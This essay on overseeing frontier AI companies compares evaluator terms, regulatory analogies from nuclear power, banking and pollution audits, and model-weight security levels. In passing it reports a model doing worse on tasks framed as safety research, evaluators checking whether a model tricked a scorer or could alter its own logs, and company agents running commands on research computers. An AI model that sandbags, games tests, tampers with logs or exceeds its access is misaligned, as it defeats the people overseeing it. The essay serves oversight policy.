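The Forum's letter covers much of what the accord leaves vague. This table compares the letter's conditions with the accord's known terms and the December deadlines.

| Condition | What the Forum asks for | What the six companies promised |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Evaluators with full editorial control. AI companies do not own or govern them, give them other significant business, or make any reward depend on their findings | An "independent" auditor or evaluator, with no reported test of independence |
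| Several evaluators | Multiple organisations covering different risks, free to reveal where they disagree with each other or with company staff | One external auditor |
| Transparency | Openness about methods, findings and terms of access; direct contact with the board; publication after limited redactions | Reports to a board committee; no reported duty to publish |
| Protection from retaliation | Protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues after unflattering findings | Nothing reported |
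| Access | The same systems, data, tools and rooms as senior staff who do comparable work, and candid private talks with employees | No reported level of access |

The accord is stronger than the Forum's conditions in one respect, because it makes a committee of directors responsible for getting problems fixed. The Forum's conditions cover only how evaluators find and report problems.

The auditor also has a narrower job than the evaluator. Under the accord, an auditor assesses whether a company's controls work. The Forum wants evaluators to assess the risks themselves, including serious incidents and the company's training and deployment practices. For example, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI made the mistake of letting the test run continue. An auditor could still have recorded that the control worked.

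The Forum wants industry and lawmakers to standardise and enforce conditions like these, and gives AEF-1, a set of standard terms for outside evaluations, as an example. With standard terms, an evaluator does not have to negotiate access, independence and publication separately with each company, which usually has the stronger bargaining position. Standard terms would also let readers see quickly where an evaluation fell short. The letter cites early adoption by three evaluators: METR (in its May 2026 risk report), Transluce (in work on mental health) and SecureBio (which works on biological risks). It also says that far more work is necessary. No law requires a company to accept the terms, so an evaluator who insists on them may be denied access.

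### A week in May 2027

Suppose the imagined company from earlier hosts an evaluator on the Forum's terms and sees a jump in its model's hacking skill on Monday, 10 May 2027.

The evaluator sees the score that day because they use the same internal tools as the company's own risk staff. On Tuesday they read transcripts of the test to find out whether the model solved the exercises or tricked the scorer. They also repeat some exercises with a different stated purpose, because GPT-6 Astra did worse work on tasks presented as safety research. On Wednesday they talk privately with the engineers who ran the test, including one who thinks the result is a fluke. On Thursday they review security by checking who can use the model, who could copy its weights, and whether the model could alter the logs of its own behaviour. If they need customers' data, the company may refuse access. On Friday, 14 May,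 the evaluator sends the board an assessment that records the engineer's disagreement.

The directors would then know about the result within a week. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the AI Office might still have to wait until 20 September, more than four months later. The Forum's conditions require "prompt and unfiltered" contact with the board and "other privileged oversight bodies". A regulator could be one of these, but the letter leaves this unclear. The reported terms of the accord include no report to the government. A secrecy agreement might forbid the evaluator from telling officials unless it contained an exception.

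A government that wanted the news in May would therefore need a law, or a clause in the evaluator's contract, that let the evaluator report to it without the company's consent. Engineers speak less freely to someone who may pass on what they say, but keeping the list of reportable findings short would reduce their reluctance. The list could include stolen weights, loss of control over a model, and a test result above a danger level in the company's own safety framework. Everything else would go only to the board unless officials asked for it.

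The company would still make the redactions before publication, but the Forum would let it remove material only temporarily, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. These grounds are broad enough that Anthropic could defend its redactions to METR's report as protecting intellectual property or public safety. The time limit would probably matter more than the list of grounds, because the evidence would eventually be published. However, the letter does not specify how long a redaction may last, and a year is a long time in this field. Officials with security clearance should still be able to read the unredacted text.

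### Government staff, nonprofits or paid auditors

Government staff could hold the security clearances that assessing biological weapons risks may require, and a law could give them a right of entry that no company could withdraw. The SAFE AI Act, a bill before Congress, would use government evaluators. However, such evaluators are vulnerable to political influence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at CAISI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. The Forum's conditions protect evaluators from the companies but do not address pressure from a government. An official working inside every leading company would also know a great deal that a president could use against a disfavoured company.

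Nonprofit evaluators have done the most revealing work so far, but they depend on donors for money and on the companies for access. A company can decline to invite them back, which gives them a reason to soften their criticism, though METR's criticism of Anthropic suggests that they can resist this pressure.

Paid auditors could expand fastest. Accounting and security firms already know how to check whether an organisation follows its own procedures. In 2025 the start-up AIUC released a framework for AI safety audits, developed with input from AI companies and more than 250 executives of large firms. But the client chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement with a poor record in other industries. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the AI auditors. The question is a good one, though Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would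 presumably gain from stricter rules on who may do this work. The Forum does not forbid a fixed fee, but it would exclude a firm that also sold the company significant consulting services, which may rule out some of the largest candidates.

These groups suit different parts of the job. A paid auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised. Interpreting a strange result takes researchers who could have designed the test, and only a government can compel a company to let evaluators in. If a public body chose the evaluators and paid them from a levy on the companies, they would not depend on the goodwill of a company or donor for work. The public body would still have to resist political pressure, so its evaluators would need a right to publish.

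All three would recruit from the same small pool of people. METR used about two and a half full-time people for 11 weeks to study one question at one company. The EU's Code of Practice covers four kinds of risk. If each risk took two and a half people year-round at each company, six companies would need 60 evaluators. The AI Office's model evaluation unit had 36 people in the summer. Illinois will also need qualified auditors from 2028. AI companies offer such people far higher salaries than governments or nonprofits do. AI agents can read transcripts faster than people, but someone has to check their work, as the investigators at OpenAI learned. Evaluators could also rotate between companies, which would spread scarce skills but give the same people access to several competitors' secrets.

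### Ties to effective altruism

Critics have also questioned the evaluators' motives. Several evaluators have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Many of its members consider extinction from AI one of the world's most important problems. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, used to work for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large grant-maker close to the movement. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, joined the US AI Safety Institute (which became CAISI) in April 2024. The month before, VentureBeat reported that some government staff had threatened to resign over his expected appointment because they feared that ties to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity.

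One criticism is that people who expect a catastrophe will find signs of one. Another is that they are too close to Anthropic, which has drawn staff and early investors from the same circles. METR's record fits neither very well. It twice criticised Anthropic's reasoning about automated research, but it also judged that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. People who see no danger in AI may also have little reason to give up a company salary to evaluate it for risks.

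But one organisation's record does not settle the question for others, and friendships between evaluators and the people they evaluate are a conflict of interest in any movement. The Forum's second condition is a better safeguard than a test of anyone's beliefs. The Forum's signatories include Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic of predictions of AI catastrophe, and Joy Buolamwini, known for research on bias in facial recognition. If evaluators with such different views examined the same model and agreed, their finding would be hard to dismiss as the product of one ideology. The evaluators would also have to disclose their funding and past employers.

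### Employees as a second channel

Evaluators learn much of what they know from employees, who may notice a problem long before an outsider knows to ask about it. On the day the companies signed the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' security months before the Hugging Face break-in. Citing company emails the newspaper had seen, Duball adds that executives had called for faster testing, which went ahead without appropriate security checks.

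Ten days later, on 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company called their conduct a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

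It is unclear from the public accounts who is right. A company must be able to punish employees who leak its secrets, even to a respected evaluator, but a company that wanted to silence critics could also claim it was punishing a leak. Either way, employees who don't know what they are allowed to discuss will tell evaluators less. The Forum asks for candid private conversations with staff, but its protection from retaliation covers only the evaluators. Even an evaluator with excellent access may learn little from engineers who fear for their jobs. Companies could reduce the uncertainty by agreeing in writing, before an evaluation starts, which subjects staff may discuss, and by promising not to punish anyone for discussing them.

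The law offers little help with such conversations. California's SB 53 does not protect warnings to a private evaluator such as METR.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would extend protection to employees and contractors of AI companies across the country. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would cover reports of a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company had broken no law. It would also cover reports of security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, so an employee could report badly protected weights before a theft. Someone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to court if the department took longer than 180 days to decide. Remedies would include reinstatement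 and double back pay, and a company could not use an employment contract to make staff give up these rights.

The bill would protect an engineer who trains models but has no safety duties, whom SB 53 leaves unprotected. But it covers only disclosures to government officials, members of Congress and people inside the company, so a conversation with a private evaluator would probably still be unprotected. Congress could close the gap by adding evaluators who meet a recognised standard such as AEF-1 to that list.

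The bill does not appear to have passed either chamber. Trump opposes federal AI legislation, and in September Speaker Mike Johnson described agreement in the House as "elusive". If the bill has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

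## Inspection in nuclear power, banking and pollution control

AI companies are only now hiring their first regular outside auditors, so there is little evidence on whether close oversight of them works. There is more evidence from older industries. Government inspectors have worked full-time at American nuclear plants since the 1970s, and teams of examiners monitor large banks year-round. In India, a randomized trial tested what happens when factories stop choosing and paying their own pollution auditors.

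### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator of civilian nuclear power, stations at least two resident inspectors at every plant. According to the NRC, they visit the control room, read the operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and check whether the plant has fixed problems it found earlier. Employees can bring them safety concerns. They make some inspections at night and on weekends, and they give the agency its first assessment of any incident. If they find a serious problem, they promptly tell both the plant's operator and NRC management, which considers whether to take enforcement action. NRC management can therefore learn of such a problem within a day, although the inspectors' written reports are quarterly.

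The programme began as a trial in June 1974, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s First-line Nuclear Defenders*. In 1978 the NRC assigned 20 inspectors to plants. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 sped up the expansion, and by 1981 every operating plant had resident inspectors. It took an accident to make the programme a priority, but the NRC could then expand it quickly only because it had already tried the idea. This history supports Winter and Bullock's case for preparing early.

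Inspectors usually live near the plant, so they could easily become friends with the people they inspect. The NRC discourages them from attending social events with plant employees, makes them disclose existing relationships, and moves them to another plant after seven years at most. They also occasionally inspect other sites to stay objective.

It is hard to measure how much safer all this makes the plants, because every operating plant has had inspectors for over forty years and researchers have no uninspected plants for comparison. The NRC's *Resident Inspector Program* credits the inspectors with having "directly contributed to plant safety", but the agency is assessing its own staff.

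The best-known failure occurred at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002, workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole most of the way through the reactor vessel's steel lid. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found that NRC inspectors at the plant had known of signs of leakage and corrosion but had not recognised their importance.

AI companies resemble nuclear plants in that they have few sites, work goes on around the clock, and employees often notice trouble first. The number of inspectors needed is also manageable. Six AI companies might need about 60 evaluators, while the NRC has about 150 inspectors, including those at fuel facilities and construction sites.

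The main difference between nuclear and AI inspection is that a nuclear inspector checks a slowly changing machine against detailed federal rules, while an AI evaluator has few agreed rules to apply and the model may change every week. Expertise in AI also goes out of date much faster. NRC inspectors take refresher training on their type of reactor every three years, which would not be nearly often enough for someone assessing frontier models. A thief can also copy a model's weights and run them elsewhere, out of the inspector's sight, whereas a reactor cannot leave its site.

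### Examiners inside large banks

Bank examiners work more like an AI evaluator would, because they judge how well a company understands its own risks. The Federal Reserve assigns a dedicated team to each bank with more than $100 billion in assets. The team meets managers regularly, reads internal risk reports and examines particular subjects in depth. Some examinations cover the same subject at several banks at once, so examiners can see which bank differs from the others.

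The team gives the bank confidential ratings and orders it to correct faults. The most common orders, which are informal and confidential, are the "matter requiring attention" and a more urgent version that requires immediate action. If the bank does not comply, supervisors can move on to a written agreement, a public enforcement action, fines or limits on growth and dividends.

Researchers cannot measure the effect of bank supervision by comparing closely supervised banks with the rest, because supervisors spend more time on banks that are large or already in trouble. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) avoids this problem by using the Federal Reserve's division of the country into twelve districts, whose borders have stayed the same since 1913. Each district's supervisors pay most attention to their own largest banks, so a medium-sized bank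 may get a lot of attention in a district of small banks and much less in a district of large ones.

Hirtle and colleagues confirmed this with confidential records of how supervisors spent their hours from 2006 to 2014. They then matched each bank that was among roughly the five largest in its district with two banks that ranked lower in other districts but were similar in size, complexity, market share and type of business. The sample ran from 1991 to 2014 and included 2,959 quarterly observations of the top-ranked banks.

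| Measure | Top-ranked banks compared with their matches |
|---|---|
| Hours of supervision | About twice as many |
| Share of loans in serious arrears | 25% lower (0.48 percentage points) |
| Variability of earnings | 40% lower |
| Capital held against losses | No significant difference |
| Profitability and growth | No significant difference |

The gap was widest in downturns, when a bank failure does the most harm to others. Hirtle and colleagues estimate that 20% more hours of supervision reduces the variability of earnings by 9–10%, which lowers the risk of default as much as an extra 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital would.

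The results are impressive for a policy that seems to have cost the banks little. But the difference in bad loans is only weakly significant in the simplest comparison, and top-ranked banks may differ from their matches in unmeasured ways. All three researchers also worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which itself supervises banks, when they wrote the paper. However, according to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, other studies have found similar results using different methods, such as comparing banks at different distances from a supervisor's office.

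The study measures ordinary risk and is less informative about catastrophe, because bank failures were too rare in the sample to analyse. It also leaves out the largest banks, because no similar banks exist elsewhere to match them with. A frontier AI company resembles the excluded banks more than the ones studied, and the catastrophe that advocates of AI oversight worry about has never happened.

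### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 even though its supervisors had most of the information they needed. The bank, which served technology start-ups, tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It put much of its customers' money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. California's regulator closed it on the morning of 10 March.

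The Federal Reserve published a review of its own conduct in April 2023. The review's *Executive Summary* and the chapter *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* describe how slowly supervisors acted on what they found.

| Date | What supervisors saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Basic weaknesses in the bank's planning for large withdrawals | Issued six findings but kept the rating for liquidity (access to cash) satisfactory |
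| May 2022 | An ineffective board, risk programme and internal audit | Issued three urgent findings and gave the bank 90 days to respond |
| August 2022 | A shortfall of about $18 billion in the bank's own 30-day stress test | Lowered some ratings, for the first time since 2017, but still judged the bank's liquidity adequate |
| October 2022 | New assumptions that made the bank's modelled cash needs about $13 billion smaller | Planned to examine the assumptions in 2023 |
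| November 2022 | Unreliable models of interest-rate risk | Issued one finding and planned another downgrade |
| March 2023 | The run on the bank | Had still not delivered an enforcement agreement after more than seven months of preparation |

The supervisory team had grown from about eight people to 20 in 2021, so a lack of staff does not fully explain the delay. When the bank failed, it had 31 open findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Only seven concerned liquidity or interest-rate risk, the two problems that brought it down, while about a dozen concerned computer systems and data security. This gives some support to a witness who told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that supervisors had concentrated on processes instead of material risks.

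In August 2026, two other bank regulators told their examiners to focus on material financial risks, as Sanneh (2026) reported in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*. This could prevent some of the distraction, but examiners must still know which risks are material. Examiners at Silicon Valley Bank did not treat interest-rate risk as material until late 2022, so they had never examined it thoroughly.

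The Federal Reserve's review found that supervisors waited to act because they kept gathering evidence and looking for consensus. It attributed the delay partly to policy changes after 2018. Staff said they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. In 2021 supervisors told the bank to expect an enforcement agreement on its technology, then dropped the plan because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

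An outside review by the consulting firm Starling reached a different conclusion in September 2026. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) describes Starling's preliminary findings that staff knew or should have known of the bank's weaknesses by March 2022, and that examiners thought it personally safer to do nothing than to risk a mistake. Starling rejected the policy changes as a cause and cleared Randal Quarles, who was in charge of supervision when the Federal Reserve made them.

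The Federal Reserve has not published the full report, so outsiders cannot check its reasoning. In a letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators had already questioned Starling's independence because of its apparent ties to Quarles. The two explanations are also easier to reconcile than the dispute suggests, because an examiner who expects no support from superiors has good reason to think doing nothing is safer.

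The most worrying part for AI is that the bank's supervisors already had the legal powers they needed. In the worked example on option value, oversight was worth 9.3 before running costs if the government acted on 60% of its alarms, but only about 1.6 if it acted on 10%. An AI regulator could easily be as hesitant as the bank's supervisors, since it would have less experience and a weaker scientific basis for its judgments. It would also face companies whose products were selling well, and the bank's strong profits had made its supervisors less worried about its poor controls.

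AI companies can change how they measure risk, much as the bank changed its assumptions. A company that dislikes a test result can choose another test or count a model's refusal as a lack of ability. An overseer who sees only the new score will think the risk has fallen. Overseers can prevent this by requiring companies to report both results whenever they change a method, and by treating the less favourable one as correct until someone has checked the change.

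Oversight that depends on a firm's size can also lag behind rapid growth. In 2018, the Federal Reserve raised the asset threshold for its stricter supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed that supervision of Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years. The Federal Reserve now plans to raise its thresholds for tougher standards again (Berry, 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*). California's SB 53 has a similar weakness, because a fast-growing start-up escapes most of the law's duties until its revenue reaches the threshold.

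The comparison with banking fails when it comes to recovering from mistakes. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, the government protected depositors beyond the usual insurance limit of $250,000, and the Federal Reserve could study its own errors. Regulators can also express most banking risks in dollars and compare them with a long record of failures. Nobody can insure the public against losing control of AI, and a regulator may be unable to correct its mistake afterwards.

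### Auditors chosen by their clients

Silicon Valley Bank also had a private auditor, KPMG. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2025) spent 28 months studying KPMG's audits of three banks that collapsed in 2023. It concluded that the firm had known for years about the problems that led to each failure and ignored them or explained them away. KPMG earned nearly $20 million from auditing the three banks in 2022, according to National Mortgage News' *Senate report*. KPMG's lead audit partner for Signature Bank, one of the three, became the bank's chief risk officer within months of signing an audit opinion.

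These facts suggest a conflict of interest, but they do not prove that an auditor paid differently would have done better. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this directly in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute had to send the state regulator a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

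The trial covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system, which made four changes:

- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random;
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of an honest audit;
- independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements soon after the auditor's visit;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

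The other 240 plants kept the old system. Their auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Across all the pollutants measured, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new system reduced that share by about 80%, to roughly 6%.

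Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better people. The plants' emissions also fell modestly, by about 0.21 standard deviations. The largest reductions were among the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator could shut them down.

Because the trial introduced all four changes together, it cannot show how much each one contributed. A regulator that copied only the random assignment might get a much smaller effect.

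The AI companies that signed the White House accord will each hire their own external auditor, which is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Requiring auditors to hold a government licence, as some draft laws propose, would not remove their conflict of interest, since Gujarat's auditors already needed the state's approval. The Gujarat trial strengthens the case for having a public body choose the auditors and pay them from a levy on the companies.

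The repeat measurements would be harder to copy in AI oversight. A second engineer can measure the same chimney with the same instrument and expect a similar reading. Two AI evaluators can rerun a standard test and compare scores, but nobody knows the true risk of losing control of a model, so their estimates of it can't be checked the same way. Bonuses for accuracy would therefore work for test results and simple facts, such as who has access to the weights, but much less well for overall judgments of risk.

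### How inspectors come to side with companies

Regulatory capture occurs when an overseer begins to serve the industry it oversees. Money is one cause, but an inspector may hope for a job at the company, like it and its staff, or depend on its engineers to explain everything. Pressure can also come from the inspector's own superiors. According to the Senate Banking Committee, Democratic senators in 2026 asked Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, about reports that she may have pressured or removed examiners after bank executives complained. These are allegations, but even such a rumour could discourage an examiner from writing a critical report.

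Each of the usual remedies has a drawback. Rotating examiners limits friendships but loses knowledge. When Silicon Valley Bank got a new team in 2021, the examiners needed considerable time for their first assessments, and the good rating they inherited made them reluctant to downgrade the bank. An AI company could train and begin using a new model in that time. Staggering evaluators' terms so that one stays when another leaves would help, and so would a rule that a new team starts without the old team's rating.

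Requiring evaluators to wait before joining a company they have evaluated would address the KPMG problem. It would also make evaluators even harder to recruit, so a government might have to pay them during the waiting period.

None of this helps an honest inspector who is afraid of being wrong. After Starling's findings, the Federal Reserve began requiring examination teams to report to the head office every month any matter on which they were unsure whether to act. This moves the decision to someone with more authority and leaves a record if that person does nothing. The practice requires few resources, and AI evaluators could adopt it immediately. But someone has to read the reports, and Bowman has cut the Federal Reserve's supervision division by about 30%.

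A stronger remedy would be an if-then rule whose restrictions took effect automatically unless a named official lifted them. The official could still give in to the company, but would have to give reasons in writing. A false alarm would bring needless restrictions, so the rule would suit only triggers that are rarely set off by mistake.

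## Disclosing how model weights are protected

A restriction on a model, even one that takes effect automatically, binds only the company that trained it. If thieves have copied the weights, the government can order the company to stop using the model but cannot stop the thieves from running it without restrictions or monitoring. A rival with the stolen weights could gain abilities that the developer had withheld for safety reasons. A government that wants to be able to restrict models later therefore needs to know how well companies protect their weights.

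Stealing a model is much cheaper than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run the model, a thief with the weights would need only its architecture, which the weights might reveal, and computing power costing less than half a cent per thousand tokens. By 2024, at least one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

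### Five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to get at model weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each based on the kind of attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
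| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, logs of all sensitive use, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Approval by several people, interfaces that make copying difficult, attack tests by an elite outside team |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on data leaving the system, integrity tests of staff, four independent layers of security |
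| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

Each security level (SL) includes the measures of the levels below it. Strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another, since a bribed employee can still steal the weights from a company with excellent network security. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but were deeply divided about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet achieve SL5.

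A nonprofit task force that includes security engineers from the companies is now working on SL5. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Preparing early keeps that option open, because the necessary buildings and chips take years to design and can't be bought in an emergency. The standard is mainly for a company close to fully automating AI research. If the AI Futures Project is right that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, SL5 will come too late to protect the first such system.

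The draft standard would keep weights in enclaves, isolated systems whose outgoing connections are physically too slow to carry the weights away quickly:

time to copy = size of the weights / maximum output rate

If the weights take up 4 terabytes and the limit is 2 megabytes per second, copying them would take about 23 days. The imagined company from earlier sections noticed a theft on 8 November that had begun on 1 November. With this limit, the thieves would have had less than a third of the weights by then. But the limit only works if it covers every way out and the company notices the copying before it is complete. RAND's experts also disagreed about whether such limits work and whether they would seriously hamper legitimate use.

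### What outsiders know about the companies

Companies rarely disclose their security level. AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that Google's documentation for Gemini 2.5 described its security as "aligned with RAND SL2". *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a more recent essay, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3, which would leave them vulnerable to attacks by states. The minimum security goal in the EU's Code of Practice is also about SL3. In *Security*, an undated talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says researchers sometimes still keep weights on their laptops, which would fail even SL2.

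Known incidents suggest where some of the weak points are. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and learned how its researchers design models. In April 2026, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day of its limited release. In July, OpenAI's own agents ran commands on the company's research computers. Thiergart and colleagues count a model that does this as an insider threat, but their first draft contains no measures designed specifically for that threat.

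None of these accounts describes a theft of weights. That is only slightly reassuring, because many of RAND's national security interviewees said the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. A government that relied on news reports would probably underestimate the problem.

Rivals can also copy a model's abilities without its weights by training their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. US agencies said in September 2026 that six China-based companies had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, thinks companies may be able to stop direct attempts fairly easily, but not the purchase of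 conversations from third parties. Research methods are harder still to protect. An employee can give some of them away in a brief conversation, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026). Security reports that covered only the weights would miss both distillation and the leaking of research methods.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields. They ranked sharing incident reports second in importance and methods for auditing AI companies' security seventh. Three of the paper's authors work for a company that sells such audits, a conflict of interest they disclose.

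### RAND's four options

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) looks to other American industries for ways a government could get AI companies to improve their security. It examines the security rules for chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear power, classified government contracts, other sensitive defence information, cloud services, health records and payment cards. It also draws on a literature review and 17 interviews, though few were with current employees of AI companies.

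The clearest finding is that companies' own assurances are not enough. The Defense Department used to let contractors certify their own cybersecurity. In 2019, auditors checked a sample and found that some lacked basics such as multifactor login. Audits of health care organisations also uncovered widespread failures. But government rules have weaknesses too. The chemical programme did not update its cybersecurity guidance for more than a decade, and its legal authority expired in 2023.

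Mitch and colleagues set out four workable options for AI and rated each one.

| Option | Level of security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory government standards | High | High | High |
| Standards for companies that sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

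These ratings are judgments, because too little data on security performance is public for the researchers to tell which existing regime works best. They recommend choosing according to how dangerous AI seems, so someone who takes the risk of extinction seriously would probably choose the first option.

Under that option, companies would report serious security incidents within 72 hours and send a risk report every quarter, including how long they took to detect and respond to intrusions. They would also describe how they protect their weights, as they would have under the abandoned federal rule of 2024, but government hackers would now test those claims. The regulator would publish a yearly summary without company names. It could set deadlines for repairs, impose fines and, in severe cases, halt training until the company fixed the problem.

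The fourth option could start sooner, because companies could invite government testers in. Commercial attack tests typically last two to three months, whereas a US government team spent about eight months testing a single federal agency. A government team can also use classified knowledge of foreign spies' methods to imitate them.

### A confidential security report

Suppose the imagined company sends the government a security report in October 2027, before the theft. All the figures in this table are invented.

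| Subject | Could be public | Government only | Stays in the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can reach the weights | Direct access needs two people's approval | 12 people have direct access; 900 use the model through an interface that cannot export weights | Names and login details |
| Copying | The company logs every copy and limits output | 3 copies; a limit of 2 megabytes per second; 2 unapproved attempts blocked | Encryption keys and system settings |
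| Insider checks | Everyone with direct access must pass regular checks | 11 of 12 checks are up to date | Personal files |
| Attack tests | Who ran the last test, when, and which attackers the company aims to stop | Testers reached the weights in 1 of 5 attempts; 2 serious flaws remain open | The steps of the successful attack |
| Time to detect an intrusion | Yearly figures for the whole industry | Usually 9 hours; 6 days at worst | The rules that trigger an alarm |

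An official could infer from the third column that the company should have time to stop a thief, since its slowest detection took six days and copying the weights would take 23. But the 23-day estimate would not hold if the testers who reached the weights had found a way around the output limit, so the official should ask whether they did. The official should also ask why one person's check is overdue and whether that person still has access.

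The information in the public column would let outsiders compare companies' goals and notice if a company had not tested its security for two years. It leaves out how far each company falls short of its goals, because a public ranking would show thieves which company to target first. Inspectors should be able to read most of the information in the last column at the company's offices without taking copies away, but they would not need the encryption keys.

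### A file worth stealing

If every company reported its weaknesses to one office, a spy who broke into that office could learn how to attack them all. This is a serious objection because RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. Mitch and colleagues note that firms can also be reluctant to tell the federal government about incidents and vulnerabilities.

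The best way to limit what a spy could learn from the office's files is to keep few details in them. A report that a company has two serious unfixed flaws is much less useful to a spy if it doesn't describe them, but it still tells an official enough to set a deadline and send an inspector. The office could store each company's reports separately, on computers without an internet connection, and delete details that it no longer needs. Security reports deserve at least the protection that the government reportedly promises for models it reviews before release.

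Officials who hold only summaries of companies' security cannot easily spot a flaw that several companies share. Inspectors who visit more than one company could notice it, but they would then know the most sensitive details and would need vetting as strict as that of the staff they inspect. Even so, some risk of a leak seems better than the government discovering weak security only after a theft.

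### Small firms and slower research

Strict security rules tend to favour large companies. Many American firms with fewer than 50 employees told officials or researchers that security requirements made it hard to win defence contracts, and small health care providers struggled to complete their risk assessments. Mitch and colleagues therefore propose basing the duties on the amount of computation used in training. Models trained with more than 10^26 operations would be subject to the strictest rules, and those trained with between 10^23 and 10^26 would need yearly audits.

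The lower threshold seems too low. By the standard formula, training a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.4 trillion tokens takes about 10^23 operations, so a fairly modest project would need a yearly audit. A higher threshold would exempt most small firms, but it should still cover any that train a frontier model, because their weights would be just as useful to a thief as a large company's. Developers who publish their weights don't need to protect copies of them.

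The effect on research is harder to avoid. Some of RAND's experts wanted to let at most a few dozen people access the weights, while others thought this unnecessary or infeasible. Thiergart and colleagues would confine each enclave to one building and have staff carry larger amounts of data out on encrypted drives, which might prevent companies from training a model across several sites. Interfaces that let researchers work with a model without copying its weights would reduce the disruption but not remove it.

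A company that accepts these costs alone may fall behind less careful rivals. For this reason, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that even a safety-focused company should not adopt SL5 on its own, and considers SL3 appropriate for the models of its time. A rule that applied to all American companies would remove much of this disadvantage among them, but not against foreign rivals. Public money could also help. An essay published by the think tank IFP proposes a national programme to reach SL5.

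Reporting on security costs far less than reaching SL5. A company at SL2 could fill in the same table as one at SL4. Any company that cannot say who has access to its weights has a security problem, whatever the law requires. The government could therefore require reports before it decides how much security to demand.

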